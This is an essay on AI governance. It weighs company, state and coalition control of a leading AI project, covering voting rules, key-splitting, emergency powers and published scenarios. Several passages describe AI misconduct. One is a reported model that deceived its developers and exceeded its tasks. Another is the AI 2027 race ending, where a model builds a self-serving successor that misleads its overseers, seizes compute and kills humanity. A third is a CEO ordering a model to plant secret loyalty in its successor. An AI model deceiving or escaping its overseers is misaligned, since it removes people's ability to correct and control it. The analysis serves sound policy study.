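CERN, the model for the "Demis plan", gives each of its 25 member states one vote, although richer members pay more, and settles most questions by simple majority. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. A government can accept being outvoted about a particle accelerator because the result gives no country power over others. The United States, which is not a member of CERN, is unlikely to accept one vote in 25 over its leading AI companies. Applying CERN's publication rule to model weights would also give away the coalition's lead.

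An inspectorate doesn't build anything, so its members vote only on whether someone else has broken a rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 countries that usually decides by simple majority. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until February 2006, after inspections and negotiations. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. An AI inspectorate that had to rely on the Council would also face possible vetoes from the United States and China, home to nearly all the leading AI companies.

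Governments have so far agreed on much less. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a "coalition of the willing" to regulate AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition could set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, but it would not hold the model weights or most of the compute.

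### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Companies could form a coalition without a treaty. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed that the most advanced models be tested by a body based on FINRA, the private organization that polices American brokerage firms under government supervision. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but might later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

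The White House drafted an order to create a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

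The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. The working group disagrees about whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. The group also has not decided which companies to cover. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first evaluations, although 李 reports that some in the industry worry the Authority's standards could keep smaller competitors out of the market.

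Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the Authority's enforcement powers are also undefined. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it. No such law would require companies to belong to the Authority, so a company that disliked a decision could leave. If the three founders had one vote each, two could order the third to delay a model, and they would have a commercial reason to do so if the third was ahead. A company close to a decisive lead would probably resign before the vote.

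The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December. CNA does not mention it in its report on their December 3 meeting with administration officials. The auditors they promised under the White House Accord are due by the end of the month, so the companies will probably choose them before the Authority is ready to certify any.

### Four members and three voting rules

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often a member is decisive, meaning that a winning group would lose without it. Suppose a coalition decides by simple majority and its four members have 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of the votes. The largest member is decisive in six of the possible winning groups, and each of the others is decisive in two, so the member with 15 percent has as much voting power as the member with 25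 percent.

Under a simple majority rule, the largest member can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win only if they all vote together. Eight combinations of members can win. The largest member is decisive in six of them and each of the others in two, so the largest holds half of the 12 decisive positions, and therefore half the voting power, and the others hold a sixth each. The member with 25 percent has no more influence than the member with 15 percent, though it might have paid two-thirds more.

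Under a two-thirds rule, the largest member needs the support of any two others to pass a decision. The others together have only 60 percent of the vote, so they cannot pass one without it. The largest member is therefore the only one with a veto, whereas under unanimity every member has one.

| Rule | Power of largest member | Power of each other member | Proposals passed if each member votes yes 50% of the time | If each votes yes 80% of the time |
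|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1/2 | 1/6 | 50% | 90% |
| Two-thirds | 2/5 | 1/5 | 25% | 72% |
| Unanimity | 1/4 | 1/4 | 6% | 41% |

The last two columns assume that members decide independently, but allies often don't. If the members with 25 and 20 percent always voted together, they would act as one voter with 45 percent. That would leave three voters, any two of which could form a simple majority. The largest member's power would fall from half to a third, and the smallest member's would double to a third.

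MacAskill advises the other democracies to form a group before they negotiate with Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. But once the United States held 52 percent of the votes, it would have 100 percent of the voting power on ordinary decisions, because no bloc of other members could change the outcome.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A failed vote leaves things as they are, so a high voting threshold can protect members or endanger them, depending on what they are voting on. Suppose engineers find signs of a hidden loyalty in a model halfway through training. If the coalition needs two-thirds to halt the run, the 40 percent member can keep it going alone. If it needs two-thirds to continue past each checkpoint, the same member can stop the run alone, and any two of the others can stop it together. If every member voted at random, the run would stop a quarter of the time under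 the first rule and three-quarters of the time under the second.

A strict voting rule is easier to defend for decisions to release a model. Delay costs money and may let a competitor catch up, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A member could still abuse its veto by demanding chips or cheaper access in return for its vote.

Strict voting rules work worst when the coalition is under attack. If hackers are copying the weights, a failed vote means nobody responds, and even governments that agree may need a day to consult ministers and lawyers. The coalition would have to authorize someone in advance to disconnect the data center, move the weights or strike back. The obvious choice is the member that runs the system, which would usually also be the strongest member.

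The United Nations did something similar in the Korean War, when the Security Council asked the United States on July 7, 1950, to lead a unified command and choose its commander. Fifteen other countries sent combat troops, but Washington controlled the war, and British Prime Minister Clement Attlee had to fly there that December to ask about the atomic bomb. An American general still leads the command, and the United States could veto any Council attempt to end it.

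If a coalition gave one member emergency command of its AI project, that member's staff would have the running model, the security records and the best knowledge of the threat. The other members would have to rely on what they were told. The commanding member could also argue that improving the model was necessary for defense. If research ran at ten times its old speed, a 30-day emergency would produce what used to be ten months of progress under that member's direction, and the member might end the emergency with a lead over its partners.

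The coalition could limit this danger by letting the commander shut systems down but not start new research. The authority could also expire after, say, 72 hours unless members voted to extend it. If extending it took a two-thirds vote, a member with 40 percent of the votes would need the support of two others to keep its emergency powers, whereas if ending it took a two-thirds vote, that member could veto its own removal. The expiry date would work only if somebody could make the commander hand back the system.

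### Keys, sites and the right to leave

A vote to halt a training run has no effect if the data center's operator ignores it. The Intelsat allies had some physical leverage because satellites were useless without ground stations, which members could build and run themselves. In an AI project, votes would bind the strongest member only if the others also held something it needed in order to run or use the model.

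MacAskill suggests encrypting the weights and splitting the key so that six of the nine founders must cooperate to unlock them. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. A simple version uses a straight line. If the secret key is 7, the line starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, reaching 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. Each of three members receives one of those three points. Any two members can redraw the line and follow it back to 7, but one member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through that member's point. To require six members, the scheme uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

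Under MacAskill's version, the eight other founders could unlock the weights without the United States, although his voting rule would not let them lawfully release them. The United States would surely object. One solution is to divide the key into 12 parts, give the United States four and each ally one, and require nine to unlock the weights. The allies' eight parts would not be enough, and the United States would need five allies.

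Split keys protect the model's weights only while they are stored. Once the members unlocked the model to run it, the operator could use it for something they had not approved. Automated research makes this weakness worse, because the next model is trained in the data center where the current one is running. The operator would have a readable copy of the new weights before anyone encrypted them. The partners' staff would need to be present during training, and the US government would have to exempt those staff from export restrictions like the one in the June letter to Anthropic.

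MacAskill would therefore also put half the data centers outside the United States and give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut down the project's sites. If the United States seized the sites on its territory, it would lose half the compute, and the others could run their copy of the model on the rest if they could unlock it. But if a single government could use the switches, New Zealand could stop a project that the other eight wanted to continue. MacAskill accepts that Washington might reject the switches. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Host governments can already physically shut down sites on their territory, so the switches would mostly make that faster and easier.

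A right to leave with a copy of the model would be a stronger protection, but MacAskill's draft treaty does not include one. The majority could not shut out a member that had a copy and enough chips, so it would have to take that member's objections seriously. A threat to leave would mean little from a member without large data centers. Every copy taken out could also create a rival, which would end the monopoly that MacAskill wants. The coalition could instead release copies only if a member broke the agreement, but somebody would have to decide in a crisis whether that had happened.

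The 2025 Intelsat study leaves open whether anyone could technically enforce the members' commitments after one of them gained a decisive advantage. Split keys and switches work best before then, because a member with a much stronger model might break into the other sites or build an equivalent model at home. The other members would have to notice the breach and act while they still had leverage.

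### For and against a joint project

MacAskill mainly wants to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. He expects partners to demand checks on one another because each would fear losing its power. He also thinks few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a group of them is safer than one. A project with no close competitors could pause for a few months at a dangerous point, and it might protect its weights better than several competing companies could. Forethought's series overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), adds that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, which makes its membership and voting rules unusually important.

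MacAskill argues that the United States would gain enough from a coalition to join it. Allies would share the cost, provide researchers and guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines, while the United States kept control of daily decisions. Allies could also threaten to withhold the machines, close their markets or build a project of their own. MacAskill admits that these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all their power. However, they might not believe this until the leading company already had the chips it needed.

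The United States also shared Intelsat to win support in poorer countries during the Cold War, an aim that running the network alone would have undermined. It may not have a similar reason to share AI. A decisive AI lead has far greater military value than Intelsat did, which makes sharing it riskier. But the United States relies on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for advanced chips, whereas it could have built the satellites alone.

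One objection to the project itself is that more governments would mean more bureaucracy, and the project might fall behind a country outside it or make mistakes in controlling its own AI. Another is that more people would have access to secrets and could pass them on, as the atomic spies did. A monopoly would also remove the competitors that now limit any one laboratory's power, and if the voting rules or the shared custody failed, the member in charge would control the whole project. MacAskill gives this concentration of power as one of his main reservations. Most of the world's population would have little influence, and if China stayed out, it might race the project or attack it.

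*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes an alternative that needs less agreement. Private companies would keep developing AI under government rules, with stronger corporate governance and shareholders from many countries. The paper argues that this would be more practical than a project like CERN or Intelsat if AGI arrives soon, because companies already exist and sell shares. But shares would mostly spread the profits. Foreign investors in Anthropic, for example, can be outvoted by its founders and have no custody of its weights.

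MacAskill has become less sure of his plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that automated software research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what its developers intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this line of work, but MacAskill still wants someone to prepare a good version of the plan in case a sudden scare makes governments want one quickly.

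## What a company, a state and a coalition would do with the lead

Voting rules, company charters and export laws determine who may give orders about a model. This matters to people because they expect a company, a state and a coalition to give different orders. Any holder of the lead would have to decide whether to sell access to its best model, stop rivals from catching up, and slow down for safety. It would also have to decide which military and surveillance uses to allow and who gets the money. The table lists the choices each holder would most likely make, based on its incentives and what similar holders have done.

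| Decision | Company | State | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access or withhold it | Sell, unless using the model itself pays better | Reserve the strongest uses for its own agencies | Serve members first |
| Leave rivals alone or stop them | Outsell them | Hold back foreign rivals | Hold back outsiders |
| Slow down for safety | For weeks or months | Only if it fears the AI more than its rivals | Possibly, if every member agrees |
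| Military and surveillance use | Allow most of it, perhaps with limits | Allow it | Allow it against outsiders |
| Share the gains | Pay shareholders, and give some away | Share with citizens, if they can demand it | Share among members |

The evidence is limited because it all comes from companies and governments with close rivals, and the holder of a decisive lead would have none.

### Companies sell most of what they build

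An AI company has to keep selling new models to pay its bills. In the quarter before Anthropic published its prospectus, more than 80 percent of its revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. One supplier, SpaceX, will charge it about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it releases new models.

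Companies have sold models that they rate as dangerous. OpenAI gives its highest rating for hacking ability, Critical, to models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In October it released a model with that rating, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ChatGPT subscribers and to outside developers, who pay half as much for it as for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. It is also rated Critical and is the first model OpenAI has sold with a High rating for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Terra kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra.

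AI companies also held models back in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organizations, for cyber defense. By early June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. Later that month Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5.

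OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The model had tried to deceive the company's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the cancellation.

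The Mythos decision is better evidence of restraint because Mythos worked and Anthropic could have sold it widely, whereas few customers would want an assistant that ignores instructions. In both cases, though, the company was selling a newer model about two months later.

A developer can also keep using a model that it withholds from customers. A company with a decisive lead might earn more by using the model to design drugs or software than by renting it to firms that would do the same. Companies sell access today partly because their customers could otherwise buy from someone else. Price cuts show how strong that pressure is. OpenAI cut prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September.

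A stock market listing also gives a company a share price that reacts to every delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public in November. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that if a safety decision hurts profits, the price will fall and investors will push back, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he postponed Anthropic's next training run, and the shares rose.

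Times Leader's *Anthropic's IPO launch filled with contradictions* reports that Amodei also compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and suggested driving at 90 for now. That would still be 50% faster than the old pace. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private companies when they held back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is too early to say whether going public makes such decisions rarer.

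### States put security first

A government can pay for AI out of taxes, so it has less need than a company to sell access. Its strongest incentive is to stay ahead of foreign rivals and use the model against them. In June the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive hacking, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report, and nobody outside knows whether the engineers help with live operations. But the report is consistent with the agency's job, which includes breaking into foreign networks.

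Within about two months of Mythos's announcement, companies were using it for defense and the state was reportedly using it as a weapon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic probably saw no conflict with its principles, since the limits it had defended against the Pentagon were meant to protect Americans. By May the Pentagon had signed deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia instead, but if one company had a decisive lead, the Pentagon would have no such alternatives.

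Washington has so far refused to slow AI development. Trump dropped a planned order on model reviews in May because he feared losing ground to China, and he later rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace. His government is also already trying to hold China back by using export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese companies.

The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for merging two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. As a result, Beijing may see every safety rule as a way to exclude it, and pull its own companies closer to the state. The magazine finds more promise in a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States could use its lead to build a global oversight system that might include China. A state with a secure lead could safely make that offer, but it would also need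 China's agreement less.

### Precedents for coalitions

No coalition has ever controlled a frontier model, so the only evidence is how allies have handled other technologies. Those precedents include both restraint and the lack of it.

Coalition members have usually shared access to technology with one another and kept it from their enemies. Intelsat, a satellite network, let almost any country join and had about 80 members by 1973. But from 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran COCOM, a committee that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Members sometimes broke its rules. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union machinery that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. If a coalition tried to keep AI chips from its rivals, its own firms would face the same temptation to sell.

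Democratic partners may check what each member does to the others, but they have less reason to protect outsiders. Britain had a formal right to object to the atomic bombing of Japan, but agreed to it. The five English-speaking countries in MacAskill's plan already share intelligence, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that agencies in two of them, the United States and Britain, collected communications on a huge scale.

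States have slowed down together before, although that case involved rivals as well as allies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Coalitions have found it harder to share beyond their own members. Covax, an international program to distribute Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021. Richer countries bought most of the early supply for themselves, and Covax delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

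### Public shares in AI profits

AI companies have promised to share some of their gains. Anthropic committed $200 million to work with governments on the economic effects of AI, about a quarter of 1 percent of what it raised from the public. Its founders, who each hold a stake worth about $23 billion, have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth (Bond, 2026, *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*), and they would choose who receives it.

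OpenAI once had a more systematic plan for sharing its profits. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that to go to its nonprofit. The 2025 reorganization replaced the cap with ordinary shares, which shows that a company can revise such a promise when it starts to look expensive.

The public could instead own part of the company. Trump showed interest in this in early June, and the government already owns a stake in Intel. A 10 percent stake in Anthropic would be worth $175 billion at its value after the first day of trading, or about $500 for each American. The income would be tiny for now. Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so a tenth would be less than 50 cents each. If a company with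 a decisive lead earned $5 trillion a year, a tenth would be about $1,500 per person per year.

The government could also get that money through taxes. The federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of taxable profits, and Congress can change the rate. Shares let the public gain from a rise in the company's value before it makes much profit, but they also give the government a financial reason to let the company race. An American fund would pay only Americans, although AI might affect jobs elsewhere just as much.

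A payment to citizens also depends on continued political support. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by half during a budget crisis, though Alaskans could at least vote him out.

### Whether the West should have one project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers what would change if the leading Western developers merged or the government shut down all but one. By "Western" they mostly mean American. They compare one project with several on four points.

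A single Western project would probably reduce racing within the West, but the gain is likely to be modest. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible. Amodei makes a similar argument about Anthropic, whose success he hopes will inspire others to a "race to the top".

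Merging the West's AI projects could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen its lead and leave more time to pause at a dangerous point. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to pause when necessary.

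It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and a very large one would have more buildings to guard and more staff who might leak information. The government could instead require strong security at several companies.

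They are most confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing or a hidden loyalty in the model. The merged project would have little commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, because the president would not have to divide his attention among several projects. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt its models and sell them. But it could abandon that policy later, whereas a company with competitors has to sell to survive.

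Hadshar and Davidson find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if securing several companies is impossible, if regulation fails to restrain them, or if China can't speed up much. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. A higher figure would favor whichever arrangement made the first system safer.

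Critics have challenged that last point. One reader argued that if AI is likely to escape human control, the number of projects matters much less than how careful the first successful one is. Another said the essay overlooked the main benefit of merging projects, which is that it would slow progress a great deal. This reader considered the Manhattan Project a poor counterexample because almost nobody in the West was building a bomb before it started. Davidson answered that he would rather have competent people choose what to slow than rely on bureaucracy to slow everything.

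A critic replied that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more people would know the secrets. Another respondent had begun a similar essay but stopped weighing the benefits because the president would choose the project's head and might choose badly. This second reply supports the original conclusion, but its reasoning depends on who is president, which could change at the next election.

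The essay also argues that a single project is not inevitable. Rising training costs would reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Outside oversight and rules on what a leader must sell could make it harder for the leader to gain a decisive advantage. The rules could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Much of the case for several projects depends on such rules. Once one project has a decisive lead, the others can no longer restrain it, even if they still exist.

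### Circumstances against ownership

Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters much less than whether the result is a good or bad version of either. The same could be true of the choice among a company, a state and a coalition. If so, the leader's behavior would depend mainly on how close its rivals are, how frightened it is and whether its AI does what it is told.

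Caution is easier with a longer lead. A six-month pause would use up all of a three-month lead but only a tenth of a five-year lead. Fear can also change a government's policy while its institutions stay the same. The United States put off a decision on the hydrogen bomb while it alone had atomic weapons, but after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead the following January. An unreliable model would limit any holder of the lead, since neither a general nor a chief executive can safely use a model that deceives its developers.

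The events of 2026 partly support this view. OpenAI cancelled one model and released another within two months, under the same chief executive and charter. The US government blacklisted Anthropic while reportedly using Mythos.

Rivals and fear mostly constrain holders that could still lose. Once nobody can challenge a holder, it has more freedom to do what it wants, so its aims and the people who can overrule it should matter more than they do now. The behavior of companies and governments in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to which of them to trust with a decisive lead.

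A public-spirited company with a decisive lead could leave many people better off than if their own government held it, which is a problem for the case for state control. Many of Anthropic's staff believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit and so think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power, a former employee said in a Washington Post article quoted in The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*. If they are right about themselves, the company might sell its models cheaply, pause for a year to test them, refuse to help any government spy on its people and give away most of its profits. However, customers could not go elsewhere if the company changed its mind, and the next chief executive might not share the founders' aims. Facebook kept talking about connecting people after it went public in 2012 while it added features to keep them scrolling, as the Bloomberg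 columnist Parmy Olson points out in the same article.

The usual reasons for preferring public control are that courts can stop a government and voters can replace it, but neither applies in a state whose leader answers to nobody. Such a leader already commands the police, the army and the tax office, so he could use the model for surveillance as soon as he had it, while a company would first have to build or win over such institutions. If AI replaced the officials who might refuse his orders, that would remove one of the few remaining checks on him. A foreign company that kept control of its own weights might then protect his citizens better than their state would, but only while it was able to refuse him.

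## Who controls the leading project in published scenarios

Anyone who writes a detailed scenario of the race to superintelligence has to decide who gives the orders at each stage. Because the writer chooses the events, a scenario is weak evidence of what will happen, but it is more useful for finding out what would have to be true for a company, a state or a coalition to end up in control.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

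Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to take charge. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected alarm to spread through Washington around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacked critical systems on its own or someone discovered Chinese spies in the leading laboratories.

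Aschenbrenner expects the companies to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud providers, rather than become government agencies. He expects them to merge more or less "voluntarily". A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would guard the weights and data centers and reserve military uses for itself, and Congress would pay for chips and power. The companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed. Allies would join through something like the Quebec Agreement, although that agreement protected Britain's veto for less than five years.

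The prediction assumes that the company needs the state and that the state acts in time. Aschenbrenner thinks a startup cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, so it would have to accept vetting, monitoring and armed protection. He is sure the state will act eventually. But he also finds it plausible that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, without needing the staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. If so, a government that acted late might never take charge.

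Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb shows how slowly a government can respond. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. His example of a faster response is March 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks of recognizing the Covid pandemic. However, a company can keep its strongest model secret, so a government may not recognize the need to act as quickly as it did when Covid was visibly filling hospitals.

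### The committee in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. Early in 2027, only about 200 employees, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know what its newest model, Agent-2, can do.

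The government gains influence in small steps. The Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain in late 2026. In February 2027 the president considers nationalizing the company, but technology industry advisers talk him out of it, and he adds security requirements to the contract instead. China steals Agent-2's weights soon afterward, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to join OpenBrain's security team. By August officials are wiretapping employees. OpenBrain cooperates because it sees the executive branch as almost the only body that could stop it.

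In October an employee leaks a memo warning that Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, may be working against its makers. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story has two endings. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. The table tracks the four decision rights from summer 2027 into each ending.

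| Decision right | Summer 2027 | Race ending, 2028 | Slowdown ending, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | OpenBrain; China has a copy of Agent-2 | OpenBrain on paper, Agent-5 in practice | Merged project under the committee |
| Control of the compute | OpenBrain, with about 20% of the world's AI compute | Agent-5 | Merged project, with about 50% |
| Direction of the research | OpenBrain's executives | Agent-5 | Committee, through AI that obeys it |
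| Authority over release and use | OpenBrain, under Pentagon security rules | Officials, who nearly always follow Agent-5's advice | Committee |

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives the committee evidence that reassures it, and within months Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's compute. Officials still have the legal right to overrule Agent-5 but rarely do, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone.

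In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close five rivals' AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This works because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue in return for places in the merged project. The enlarged committee includes the president, other officials and five to ten technology executives. The whole committee must approve changes to the rules the AI follows, and each member can read the others' conversations with it.

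The scenario's endings differ less in who holds formal authority than in whether the AI obeys anyone. This is clearest in China, where the Communist Party starts merging companies' AI research in mid-2026 and eventually controls almost all the country's AI compute, giving it formal authority over every decision. But its model does not share the party's aims in either ending, and in the slowdown ending the model secretly trades away China's interests for a share of the resources in space.

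Even if the AI is obedient, the slowdown ending leaves open who will hold power in the United States. The AI Futures Project's summary says this ending gives senior company and government officials "power over the fate of humanity". The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but its members could later keep their power or return it to democratic institutions. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both futures plausible. They think that Congress could do little if every AI system in government, industry and the military opposed it, and that its best chance would come from a split in the committee. Such a split would slow decisions in an emergency, as it would in any coalition, but it would also protect people outside the committee.

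### A chief executive in command

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published a variant of *AI 2027* in which a chief executive seizes control. The variant assumes that developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what they intend, before the models become too powerful. The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if no AI takes over first, range from 2 to 20 percent. The guesses would be higher if they included small groups of plotters.

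An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how a chief executive could use ordinary authority to gain personal control of a company's AI. If a model's written rules tell it to obey him, he could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That order would probably be legal, so training the first model to respect the law might not stop it from complying.

The slowdown ending also has potential plotters, but they hold back, some because they have scruples and others because they fear that their allies will lose their nerve or that the AI will betray them. The company also uses models with readable reasoning, which makes a hidden loyalty much easier to detect. The takeover variant therefore depends on an awkward combination, in which developers are good enough at alignment to make a model loyal, but their colleagues cannot see to whom. Solving alignment removes the danger in the race ending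 but makes a personal takeover possible.

The range of 2 to 20 percent is a small team's judgment, with no past cases to check it against. It also applies only if people keep control of AI, so the overall probability is lower. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were one half, the overall range would be 1 to 10 percent.

### Many companies under a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies must publish all their AI research, so dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. The two governments also accept what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each could destroy the other's computing if the deal collapsed.

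*total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the EA Forum, describes research transparency as the main way governments would decide what to regulate. Companies would keep building the models, within limits that governments enforced. Nobody would hold a decisive lead, because rivals could read about each advance and copy it. This transparency would directly address the danger of a secret takeoff, but it would also make it easier for a government or company outside the deal to catch up.

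In SmarterX's summary of the early chapters of *AI 2040*, Congress passes a transparency act in 2027 that changes little, and the strongest coding models refuse to help competitors. By the 2028 election, power has concentrated in the president and a handful of technology executives. The scenario's deal requires them to give up much of that power.

The outcome of Plan A depends on American leaders acting early and well. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the scenario lets America make "only good choices" while everyone else behaves naturally, including by trying to thwart it. This tests whether the plan would work if Washington wanted it, but does not explain why Washington would want it, and Trump has so far rejected calls for a slowdown. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or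 so, as opposed to just a single year".

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement has no decision procedures. This matters most when the parties disagree, for instance about whether a new model is safe enough to train. Research that everyone can read would give both governments the same facts, but they would still need a way to decide whose judgment prevails. MacAskill's plan is less ambitious about including China but much clearer about votes.

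A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that no American government in the scenario takes over the companies outright. The reader argued that voters dislike AI companies and that a takeover is the easiest promise for a candidate to explain. The reader also doubted that a president who thought superintelligence dangerous enough for a treaty with China would leave it in private hands. However, the reader overstates the president's legal power, since the Defense Production Act no longer allows requisition.

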